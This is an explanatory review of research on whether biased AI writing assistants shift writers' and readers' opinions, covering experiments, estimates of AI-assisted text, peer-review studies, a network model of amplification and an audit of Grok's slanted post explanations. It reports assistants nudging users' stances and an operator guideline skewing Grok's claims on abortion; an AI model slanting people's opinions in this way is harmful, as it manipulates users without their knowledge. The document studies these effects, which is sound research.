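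Assistants sharpened opinions in one experiment and blurred them in the other, most likely because the writers differed in how much they had committed to before they asked for help. Röttger and colleagues' participants responded to propositions that invite a yes or a no. The assistant always received a rating, reasons or a paragraph that conveyed their answer, and its task was to express that position. Extremity rose most when the assistant received bullet points, which usually list reasons for one side and leave out the doubts that a full paragraph might include.

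The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' published transcripts brought much less. One asked for essay ideas, received ten covering both sides, and only then settled on the thesis that money meets basic needs but cannot buy true happiness. Another asked whether money leads to happiness, then requested an opening from an "objective" point of view and a transition to a more subjective one. When someone asked GPT-4o mini an open question like this, it replied that the relationship was complex and gave reasons on both sides. An essay made of such answers will be neutral unless the writer adds an opinion.

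The light users in the transcripts had usually taken more of a position before asking for help. Two of the three submitted a complete draft for comments, and the third asked how money leads to happiness, which assumes that it does. This fits Jakesch and colleagues' finding that a writer's own words influence what an assistant suggests.

The question probably mattered too. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether money leads to happiness, but an awkward one to whether the government should make a vaccine compulsory. Neither team varied how much writers had committed to while keeping the question the same, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is correct, people who ask an assistant for help before making up their minds will tend to get an essay that takes no side, and people who ask afterwards will tend to get a stronger version of what they already think.

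## Looking for drift in published text

If assistants change what individual writers say, published text may show drift, a gradual change in the opinions a population expresses. Studying published text could fill gaps left by experiments, in which most participants wrote for a few minutes on a subject researchers chose. Archives of websites, papers and reviews hold years of writing by people who had their own reasons to write and often a reputation to protect.

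The main difficulty is that nobody can see what the same people would have written without AI. Suppose the tone of posts about climate change became more alarmed between 2022 and 2026. Assistants might have caused this, but so might a run of hot summers or a change in who posts. Comparing assisted posts with unassisted ones from the same week removes the effect of the weather, but people who use AI may have held different views to begin with. Researchers also need to know which texts were written with AI help, or at least how many were.

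### Estimating how much text is AI-assisted

One method counts words that language models overuse, such as "delves". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) compared the share of abstracts containing such words with the share expected from earlier years. The gap for a group of rare words was 11 percentage points, so at least 11% of abstracts in 2024 were probably written or edited with a language model. The true share could be much higher, because many assisted abstracts contain none of the chosen words.

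Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true share. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a certain word, *h* the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, *m* the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and *β* the share of papers that are AI-assisted. Then

q = (1 − β)h + βm

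Nobody can observe *m*, but it cannot exceed 1, and so

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. At least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts were therefore AI-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues looked for the set of words that gave the highest minimum. Nearly every assisted paper contains at least one word from such a set, so *m* is almost 1 and the minimum is almost equal to the true share. For full papers in December 2025, the minimum was 89%.

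The weak point is *h*, which assumes that people writing without AI would have continued the old trend. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which uses a similar method, explicitly assumes that none of the excess comes from authors imitating a style they have read elsewhere. They may well be doing so. Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use AI are starting to write like it. If that had raised the unassisted use of "these" from 33% to 40%, the minimum would fall from 25% to 17%. Other authors now avoid the telltale words, which biases the estimate downward. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small compared with direct AI editing, and point to a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with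 writing.

Another method, the mixture estimate, treats a collection of texts as a blend of human and AI writing. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) applied it to conference reviews. The researchers gave a model the instructions that human reviewers had received, had it write reviews, and recorded how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions. They then looked for the proportion *α* of AI text that made the real reviews most probable, where the probability of each piece of text is

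(1 − α) × (probability if human) + α × (probability if AI)

The estimated share of AI text depends on which model and instructions produced the AI sample. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two mixture estimates, 18% and 35%, for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. The estimate also depends on the human sample. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the method to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and got an average of 4.4% AI text. The figure was below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% in economics and management, where people already wrote more like a language model. Using separate samples for each country and field made the false readings much more even, but the average stayed at 4% to 5%.

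Detectors, in contrast, classify individual texts. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used an open detector from the company Pangram to check 490,000 English-language web pages. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages known to have appeared after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical of the rest. AI text was about ten times as common on .com sites as on .edu or .gov sites.

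The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. The Pew Research Center checked 62,370 pages with Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. But two programs that flagged pages at random, at the same rates as these, would have agreed on about 90%, because most pages are human-written. The two detectors still flagged similar shares of pages overall, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

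Even an accurate score can be misread. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reported that 273 of the 969 position papers submitted in 2026 got a Pangram score of 100%. That score means every passage appears to contain some AI text, but a human may still have written much of the paper. Position papers argue for a view, so they are more relevant to opinion than most of the other texts in the table.

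| Text | What counts as AI-assisted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | Signs of AI anywhere in the paper | 89% |
| 255-word passages from their discussion sections | Signs of AI in the passage | 68% |
| 255-word passages from their methods sections | Signs of AI in the passage | 32% |
| Web pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
| Web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI | 35% |
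| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | Signs of AI in every passage | 28% |

These figures don't measure whether AI changed anyone's stance, but they show how misleading a simple comparison of assisted and unassisted texts could be. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea in 2025 were AI-assisted, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom. A difference in opinion between assisted and unassisted papers might therefore be a difference between countries.

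### Are texts becoming more alike?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines changes in style, which are easier to measure than changes in opinion. A revised version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Its main result is that AI reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the spread around the average fell by about 11% to 29%.

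That figure comes from an experiment, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), in which researchers had three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rewrite thousands of human texts. It shows how much variety might disappear if everybody had those models rewrite everything, but published text has not necessarily changed that much. The effect also depended on the model and the material. In the 2025 version, Llama 3's rephrasing halved the variance of Reddit stories, while GPT-3.5 left the variance of a set of personal essays practically unchanged.

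Sourati and colleagues studied short stories from Reddit, local news from the website Patch and abstracts from two fields of computer science. They scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as richness of vocabulary, and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. The variance declined in all three sources after ChatGPT's release. But among the abstracts it had already been falling for years, and then fell faster. On Patch the variance dropped sharply right at the release, which seems too sudden for AI to have caused, since reporters would have needed time to start using it.

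Sourati and colleagues also tested whether a rise in AI text predicted a later fall in variance, trying every delay from one to 20 months. It did for the abstracts at delays of five to eight months, for Reddit only at 14 months, and for Patch at no delay. With 20 tests at the 5% significance level, we would expect one false positive, so the Reddit result could easily be chance. They acknowledge this risk, which is one reason they ran the rewriting experiment.

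Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared online news from 2018 and 2024 and found that words typical of AI had become more common, and that vocabulary had become more varied on one of three measures. This is compatible with the findings of Sourati and colleagues, who measured differences between texts. If every reporter started using the same wide vocabulary, each article's vocabulary would become more varied while the articles became more alike.

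### Whether the meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting preserved the core content of the texts, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI revisions changed the meaning of student essays. The two studies measured different things in different kinds of text.

Sourati and colleagues compared embeddings of each text before and after rewriting, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. They also asked four people to compare 20 rewritten Reddit texts with the originals. The average rating was 2.97 out of 3, where 3 meant only minor differences in the information conveyed. In one story, the narrator is tied to a chair with leather straps that give a "stained squeak". A model changed this to a "faint squeak", which leaves the content intact by this standard because the narrator is still tied to the chair.

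Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with the students' own. A model's revision can be very similar to the original and still differ from it far more than the writer's own revision would. The students' essays also argued for or against self-driving cars, so a revision could lose the essay's conclusion. The models made the language more emotional too, using 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, while the students' own revisions typically changed either by less than 5%.

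Researchers looking for drift in opinion need a measure that detects when a text changes sides, and embedding similarity may not. They could test this by reversing the conclusions of some essays by hand and measuring how far the similarity score falls. Until somebody does, a score of 0.95 is good evidence that a rewrite has kept to the subject but weaker evidence that it has kept the writer's opinion.

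### Peer reviews written by AI

Peer reviews avoid part of this problem because reviewers also give their verdict as a numerical score. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector it used, but the detector passed a sensible check by classifying none of the reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

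Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram independently. Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews, but also labelled as AI 3.1% of the human-written reviews that a model had only polished. They warn that the 21% may therefore be too high. This error can't account for much of the 21%, because the true share would still be about 19% even if reviewers had polished all the remaining reviews with AI.

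Pangram's "fully AI-generated" label describes a review's wording, and the verdict may be the reviewer's own, the model's or some of each. Saha and colleagues also created reviews by giving a model a person's main points, about 163 words on average, and having it expand them to about 679 words. A reviewer who works this way submits mostly AI text, but the verdict is still the reviewer's.

Abdulhai and colleagues used these reviews to see whether assistants still affect a text when the writer's professional reputation is at stake. They selected about 9,000 papers that had received one fully human and one fully AI-generated review. They say in their abstract that the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in their results differ by 0.3 points (4.43 and 4.13). Human reviewers were also 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, and AI reviews were 136% more likely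 to discuss whether others could reproduce the results.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out better papers as the reason AI reviewers give higher scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) shows how much this comparison matters in ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025. It counts a text as AI-assisted if a mixture estimate puts its share of AI text above 15%. The table shows how much higher AI reviewers' scores were, on a scale from 1 to 10, than those of human reviewers working without AI.

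| Comparison | Papers written without AI | AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted reviews, all papers | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| AI-assisted reviews, same paper | +0.24 | +0.34 |
| Reviews by GPT-4o alone, same paper (2025 only) | +1.62 | +2.25 |

In the first row, AI-assisted reviewers seem to favour AI-assisted papers. Most of this apparent favouritism disappears when reviews of the same paper are compared. Sharma and colleagues explain that AI-assisted reviews are more lenient towards weak papers, and that many AI-assisted papers are weak.

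Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't control for differences between reviewers. Somebody who is short of time may let AI write the review and also give a middling score to avoid an argument. Emi's inference from the gap in average scores, that reviewers are handing over their judgement as well as their wording, therefore depends on assuming that people who use AI would otherwise have scored papers like everybody else. The last row of the table also suggests that most AI-assisted reviewers didn't just adopt a model's verdict, since GPT-4o on its own gave far higher scores than they did.

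The final decisions on papers show why it is risky to infer a model's influence from such differences. At ICLR, a senior researcher reads the reviews of each paper and writes a summary with a recommendation. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when this summary was AI-assisted. This doesn't show that AI made the senior researchers more generous, because the model was harsher than they were when it worked alone. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write the summaries for 230 papers on its own, it accepted 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%.

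### A field study that could detect drift

To separate the effect of an assistant from the kind of person who uses it, somebody has to decide at random who gets it. A company that runs a writing assistant could do this with users who agree to take part:

1. Researchers give the assistant drafts on about ten public issues and record which side its suggestions favour on each.
2. Participants answer a survey about those issues, mixed with unrelated questions, a few weeks before anything changes.
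3. The company switches off suggestions for a random half of the participants for six months.
4. Everyone takes the survey again at the end of the six months and once more three months later. Each time, they also write a short text without AI.
5. Readers who don't know which group a writer was in score the stance of these texts and of a sample of what participants wrote during the study.

The first step matters because an assistant may lean left on one issue and right on another, and the shifts would cancel in a simple average. The unassisted texts help show whether any change in expressed opinion outlasts the suggestions. Keeping the readers blind will be harder for the everyday texts, since AI-assisted writing is often recognizable. Researchers could ask readers to guess each writer's group and check whether the guesses affected their scores.

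The study would have to be large. The formula used earlier for follow-up surveys, with the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level, gives about 390 people per group for an effect of d = 0.2 and about 6,300 for d = 0.05, the rough guess for an assistant whose suggestions split 60 to 40. The first survey can reduce these numbers because it accounts for much of the difference between people. If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, researchers need only 1 − 0.7², or 51%, as many participants, which is about 3,200 per group for d = 0.05.

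The study would also need more participants because many people rarely write about politics, and some of those who lose their suggestions will turn to another assistant. If these problems halved the average effect to d = 0.025, the study would need about 25,000 people per group before any reduction from the first survey. Researchers would also have to compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who ignored the suggestions, because dropping them would bring back the problem that people choose whether to use AI. Participants without suggestions would still read what others had written with AI. If that changed their opinions too, the difference between the groups would understate the total drift.

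A sample of this size is small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Such companies also have records that nobody else can see. An email provider can record which suggestions appeared, which ones the writer accepted and what the writer finally sent. OpenAI often receives both the draft and the revision, because users supply a text for the model to change in nearly two-thirds of ChatGPT writing requests, according to usage data that Saha and colleagues cite. Outside researchers usually get only the published text. Conference organisers are in between, since they know who wrote each review and could compare the same reviewer's scores with and without AI.

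But the companies don't know what their users believe, so even they would need the surveys. Researchers could run a smaller study without a company's help. Gmail users can switch off "Help me write" themselves, and researchers could pay a random half of a group of volunteers to do so for six months. The researchers would not see which drafts the assistant had offered, but they could find out whether the two groups' opinions had diverged.

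## How small shifts could add up across a population

If a post written with an assistant slightly shifts a reader's opinion, that reader's next post may shift someone else's, even if neither of them uses an assistant. Such a chain would be hard to follow through a whole population, so Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured which side assistants' edits favour, built a mathematical model of it.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

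They started from a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone begins with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions their contacts express. The weight on the starting opinion is called stubbornness, written *L* here. Suppose somebody starts at 0.2, has a stubbornness of 0.3 and has contacts whose opinions average 0.6. Their new opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. In the next round they again average their contacts' opinions with the original 0.2, so the starting opinion keeps the same weight in every round.

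In symbols, if xᵢ(t) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, then

xᵢ(t+1) = Lᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − Lᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight person *i* gives to person *j*'s opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1. As long as people have some stubbornness, opinions settle down without everybody having to agree.

The model has better experimental support than most of its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's remark that it is the only model of its kind tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. But according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), those experiments validated it for small and medium-sized groups, which are very different from a social media platform.

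### Adding an assistant

Tsirtsis and colleagues changed one thing. Before others see an opinion *x*, an AI turns it into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here *v* is the position the AI leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original position the AI keeps. With m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, a post at 0.3 becomes 0.38 and a post at 0.9 becomes 0.86, so both move towards 0.7. The effect is the same as giving each person an extra contact who always holds the opinion *v*. The formula can describe an assistant that edits posts or a tool that explains them to readers.

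To see how far the average opinion moves, suppose everybody uses the same assistant and is equally stubborn. Suppose also that everyone has the same total influence on others, as they would if each pair of friends gave each other's opinions equal weight. Under these assumptions, the average would stay where it started without the assistant.

Call the starting average *a*. If the assistant edited everybody's starting opinion once, the average would change by

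B = (1 − m)(v − a)

which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. Now let *S* be the total shift in the average once opinions have settled. People's own opinions then average a + S, and the edited posts average a + mS + B. Everyone gives the edited posts a weight of 1 − L and their starting opinion a weight of L, so

a + S = La + (1 − L)(a + mS + B)

Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves S = (1 − L)(mS + B), and solving for *S* gives

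S = B × (1 − L) / (L + (1 − L)(1 − m))

The fraction multiplying *B* is the amplification factor. It exceeds 1 only if m(1 − L) is greater than L, which is impossible once stubbornness reaches 0.5. So if people give at least half the weight to their own starting opinions, the network shrinks the assistant's bias.

With L = 0.3, m = 0.8, v = 0.7 and a starting average of 0.45, the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and the amplification factor is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59. The final shift is about 0.08, so a population that leaned slightly against something ends up slightly in favour of it, at 0.53. Most of the shift happens in the first three rounds, with the average reaching 0.485 after one, 0.505 after two and 0.516 after three. But a round has no fixed length, so we can't tell from the model whether that takes a week or ten years.

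Anyone who studied only the published posts would overestimate how much opinions had changed. Once opinions have settled, the edited posts average 0.56, because the assistant still slants each one. If everyone stopped using the assistant for a day, about 30% of the apparent shift of 0.11 would disappear.

### Simulations on real networks

The formula applies only to identical people in a balanced network. To relax these conditions, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the model on parts of three real social networks. The main one was a sample of Twitter with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower connections. The others came from Facebook and Google Plus.

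The researchers replaced the straight line f(x) with curves fitted to the edits that Gemma 3 12B had made to real posts on each topic. A fixed share of users, chosen at random, always posted through the assistant, and the rest never did. In the basic set-up, 40% of users started out in favour, at around 0.75, and 60% against, at around 0.25, for an average of 0.45. Stubbornness varied a little around 0.3. They ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it 20 times.

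Without the assistant, the average opinion on abortion remained on the "against" side. The average moved further towards "in favour" when more users had the assistant, which slants posts in that direction. Topics with more strongly biased edits also had larger shifts in the final average.

The researchers then varied users' stubbornness and starting opinions, and compared a network in which 60% of users had the assistant with one in which nobody did. Shifts were larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when starting opinions were almost evenly divided and the assistant favoured the slightly smaller side, because it could then bring the rest of the network over to that side. On abortion, the largest shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias (9.2 times in an earlier version of the paper).

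That is far more than the 1.59 in the worked example. With a straight-line f(x), the amplification factor cannot exceed (1 − L)/L, so a factor of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people took almost all their opinions from their contacts. The factor could also be large because the fitted curves, unlike a straight line with *m* below 1, can move opinions further apart. Real edits often exaggerate the side a post is already on, as when Llama's rewrite moved the post about feminism from 0.70 to 0.97. Where edits widen the gap between posts, *m* is in effect greater than 1, and with *m* = 1.3 and L = 0.3 the formula gives a factor of 7.8.

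If this is the reason, the result depends heavily on how the assistant edits posts near the midpoint, where a classifier's scores are also least reliable. Even a high factor can produce only a small shift. If the one-off bias is 0.01, a factor of 8.9 moves the average by less than a tenth of the scale.

In their summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) describe these as simulations of real-world social networks. The connections between users were real, but the researchers made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. The simulations therefore show what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes.

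### How well the assumptions hold

Some of the assumptions matter a lot. The table shows how the final shift in the worked example changes when one of them does.

| Change to the example | Final shift in average opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.080 |
| Only 60% of people, chosen at random, use the assistant | 0.055 |
| Readers discount half of the assistant's change to each post | 0.047 |
| Stubbornness is 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 0.029 |
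| Half the people use a rival assistant with v = 0.3 | 0.016 |

In the model, readers take each edited post at face value. That may be realistic when they don't suspect AI involvement, as in the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Readers who did suspect it might trust a post less, but they would also need to know the direction of the slant to correct for it.

Rival tools could matter most, because opposite slants largely cancel in the average. It is less clear whether tools with opposite slants exist. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested edits by models from five families, which mostly leaned the same way, so switching between them would change little. They did not test Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, asked six AI systems about abortion in conversations with scripted users. When they took a position, GPT and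 Mistral leaned liberal on average and Grok leaned conservative. If people choose an assistant that shares their politics, opposite slants could leave the average unchanged while moving the two sides further apart.

The same experiment casts doubt on the assumption of a fixed bias. Timoneda scored answers from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 and compared two versions of Grok. In February 2026, Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 when it took a position. By July, Grok 4.3 gave such users answers between about 4 and 5, while its answers to strongly conservative users averaged 0.8. So *v* can change within months and differ between users. However, these were answers to questions, and an assistant that edits posts may adapt less to its user.

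An assistant's bias could also follow public opinion. Developers train new models partly on what people write, including posts that earlier models edited. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) describes this as an extra layer of connections between people, who influence one another through the data they share and the predictions they receive. If *v* moved towards the population's average, the gap between them would shrink and the assistant would shift opinion less and less. If *v* moved towards the average of the edited posts, which already contain the slant, the shift could continue for longer.

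The model also leaves out elections, wars, court rulings and other events that change people's opinions. Suppose an event lowered everyone's starting opinion in the example by 0.05. The final average would be about 0.50 instead of 0.53, so the event would offset a little under half of the assistant's effect. Anyone comparing surveys from before and after would see a rise of 0.05 and couldn't tell how much each cause contributed.

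The model includes assistants' influence on people who read the posts but not on the writers themselves, so it may underestimate the total shift. In the experiments with biased assistants, writers' own attitudes shifted too. If some of that shift lasted, it would change the starting opinions that everyone in the model keeps returning to, and the total would be larger.

People also differ in how much they post. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (2026) adapts the Friedkin-Johnsen model to a network where most users only read, and finds that opinions can keep fluctuating instead of settling. Using the fitted curves, Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that some users' opinions on the Twitter and Google Plus networks never stopped changing, though for a different reason, while the average settled. On a real platform, the share of posts that pass through an assistant probably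 matters more than the share of users who have one.

The researchers also tried letting people use the assistant less as their opinions became stronger. The average opinion moved further in the assistant's direction, even though these people relied on it less. Perhaps the assistant had also been sharpening the posts of committed opponents, who now wrote for themselves. It is hard to predict an assistant's effect on a network from its average bias alone.

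### Data that could check the model

Ordinary opinion surveys can't do much to test whether small shifts add up across a population. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that surveys which follow the same people over time rarely record whom they talk to. Repeated surveys of whole populations are more useful as a baseline. In the European Social Survey, the distribution of opinions varies less from year to year than between countries or topics, even though individuals often change their minds. A shift of 0.08 might be visible against such a stable background, but the surveys would not show what caused it.

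An experiment on a small network could test the mechanism. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), researchers placed human participants, AI participants or a mixture of both on a grid of 25 positions. Over repeated rounds, the participants saw their neighbours' statements and chose or revised an answer. A test of the model could use only human participants and have an assistant edit the statements on some grids but not on others. Researchers could estimate each person's stubbornness from their starting opinion, what they saw and what they thought afterwards, and compare the grids to see whether the slant grew as it spread. They would need many grids, because participants on the same grid influence one another and so aren't independent observations.

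Platforms already have much of the necessary data. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found code that has Grok label posts as left, right or neutral. The code can also record how many of each kind a user has seen, though this is off by default. Combined with surveys and posts from before and after editing, such records could show whether people who saw more slanted posts changed their opinions more. The records would also be sensitive, because they come close to a file on each user's politics.

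Exposure records alone would not show whether an assistant's influence spreads from its users to their contacts, because people choose whom to follow. A company could address this by switching off its assistant in some randomly chosen communities and leaving it on in others. Comparing these communities would capture both the assistant's effect on its users and most of what spreads to their contacts. Switching it off for randomly chosen individuals, as in the field study proposed earlier, would measure the first effect but miss most of the second.

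### How one guideline slanted Grok's explanations

In the model, *v* is a given, but whoever runs a platform can change it. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed this with X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to somebody else's post. They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still available on X, along with the instructions X had made public. Grok explained each post five times, making three one-sentence claims each time, for 1,170 claims in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as for abortion, against it or taking no side.

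When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

X's instructions contained four guidelines for a good explanation. The researchers removed them one at a time and reran the test. One guideline told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who disapproves.) This guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing any other guideline did not significantly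 reduce the slant. The one about scientific evidence, for example, made Grok take sides more often, but in both directions.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and its author may never have considered it. Grok apparently took the pro-choice position to be the mainstream one and so challenged it. An operator can therefore slant explanations on a particular issue by accident, with a general instruction about tone. Doing it on purpose would be at least as easy, and Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that current EU law would prevent it.

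The audit covered one issue and a small number of old posts, and it measured what Grok wrote without testing whether anyone believed it. It was also a reconstruction, which is only as accurate as the published instructions. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's instructions that, as the programmer Simon Willison noticed, had never appeared in the published version. To find out what users of the button see, researchers would have to collect explanations from X itself, and keep collecting them because the company can rewrite a guideline at any time.

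## Whether warnings, labels and redesign help

The simplest response to a slanted assistant is to tell its users about the slant. Researchers tested disclosure on defaults before anyone tested it on writing assistants, and the results gave little hope that it would protect people.

### Disclosed defaults

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that defaults "typically work best in the dark". They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what treatment someone would want if they were dying and unable to speak. The form already had an answer ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis. Some people got a form that favoured prolonging life, and others got one that favoured comfort.

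Before they started, the researchers told some participants about the defaults and that other people were getting the opposite ones. They told the rest the same thing only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked in advance. The table shows how many people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When people learned about the default | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Effect of the default |
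|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Told before the first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told after it, answers on the second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The default still worked, as Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise, but the early disclosure seems to have removed about two-fifths of its effect. With this sample size, a drop that large could be due to chance. The last row is more surprising, because those people had just learned about the default and were filling in a blank form. On the general question of whether to put comfort or a longer life first, over three-quarters chose comfort whichever answer the researchers had ticked, which suggests that defaults have little effect on people who already know what they want.

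Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, also told people what the default was meant to achieve. When they gave away hot chocolate at one university, everyone took whipped cream if it came automatically, compared with 6% if they had to ask for it. With a sign explaining the purpose of the default, the figures were 90% and 2%. Across four other experiments, the average effect of the default was d = 1.29 with a disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

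In one of those experiments, people imagined renting a flat and chose among 14 energy-saving features. They took an average of 11.2 when the features were included by default and 5.5 when they had to add them. The default worked just as well when the landlord admitted that he wanted a tax break. People also chose no differently when they were told beforehand how the default worked. They had evidently read the disclosure, because they thought the landlord was more ethical than people who were told afterwards did.

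Steffel and colleagues think people fail to resist defaults more because they are unable to than because they are unwilling. A default brings to mind reasons for keeping it, and knowing this doesn't bring to mind reasons against it. They therefore asked some participants to write down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each feature. The default changed the number of upgrades by 4.4 when participants received only a disclosure, and by 2.4, or 46% less, when they also wrote these notes. This fits the biased scanning explanation of why writing with suggestions changes opinions, since writing the notes made people look for reasons on both sides.

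Disclosing a default does not seem to weaken its effect even when real money is at stake. In a laboratory experiment in Rotterdam and Hamburg, 498 students each received €10 and could give part of it to a climate fund. They gave an average of €1.82 with no default, €2.95 with a default of €8, and €3.04 when they were also told that the default might influence them. By a rough calculation, though, the disclosure could have removed up to half of the default's effect without the experiment detecting it.

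Pooling many experiments reduces that problem. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that transparency, if anything, made nudges work better. But 88% of those results came from tests of defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. Michaelsen, in *Transparency and nudging*, disputes on methodological grounds the claim that transparency doesn't change the outcomes of nudges.

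### Warnings to writers

In the 2026 experiment on the death penalty and three other issues, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's slant before they wrote and debriefed others straight afterwards. According to *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, neither reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised. They had expected the warning to work because most people in their first experiment had not noticed the slant, and because similar warnings have helped against misinformation.

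Research on misinformation may be a poor guide to how well warnings about biased AI writing assistants work. People who expect false claims can look for and reject them, but a writer who examines a reasonable argument against the death penalty will still find it reasonable. Scientific American describes the warning as one about misinformation, while Naaman says in the same article that the team told people the AI would be biased. The wording matters because a warning about false claims gives writers no reason to distrust a true but one-sided argument.

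Even after a clear warning about bias, writers have to think of the arguments the assistant left out, which is hard to do while its suggestion is on the screen. After a debrief, they have to estimate how far their opinions have moved and then move them back, but most participants didn't believe their opinions had moved at all. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion to have any effect.

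A warning helped people resist a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, one group read a general notice that AI models can be biased and that their developers try to correct this. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and one of these also saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. The control group saw a blank screen.

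Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group and by 0.86 points after the warning with the picture. The warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range from 16% to 40%. The partisan warning without the picture reduced it by 23%. Both reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice. In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which may explain the difference.

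The warning in the writing experiment may have failed because the suggestions appeared as grey text continuing the writer's own sentence, which left writers with nobody to argue with. The partisan warnings also named a side, which gave people a motive to resist it. But ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, and people who distrusted it were more likely to keep their mistaken belief. A product that warned its users this way would also have to be right about the slant, which can differ between issues.

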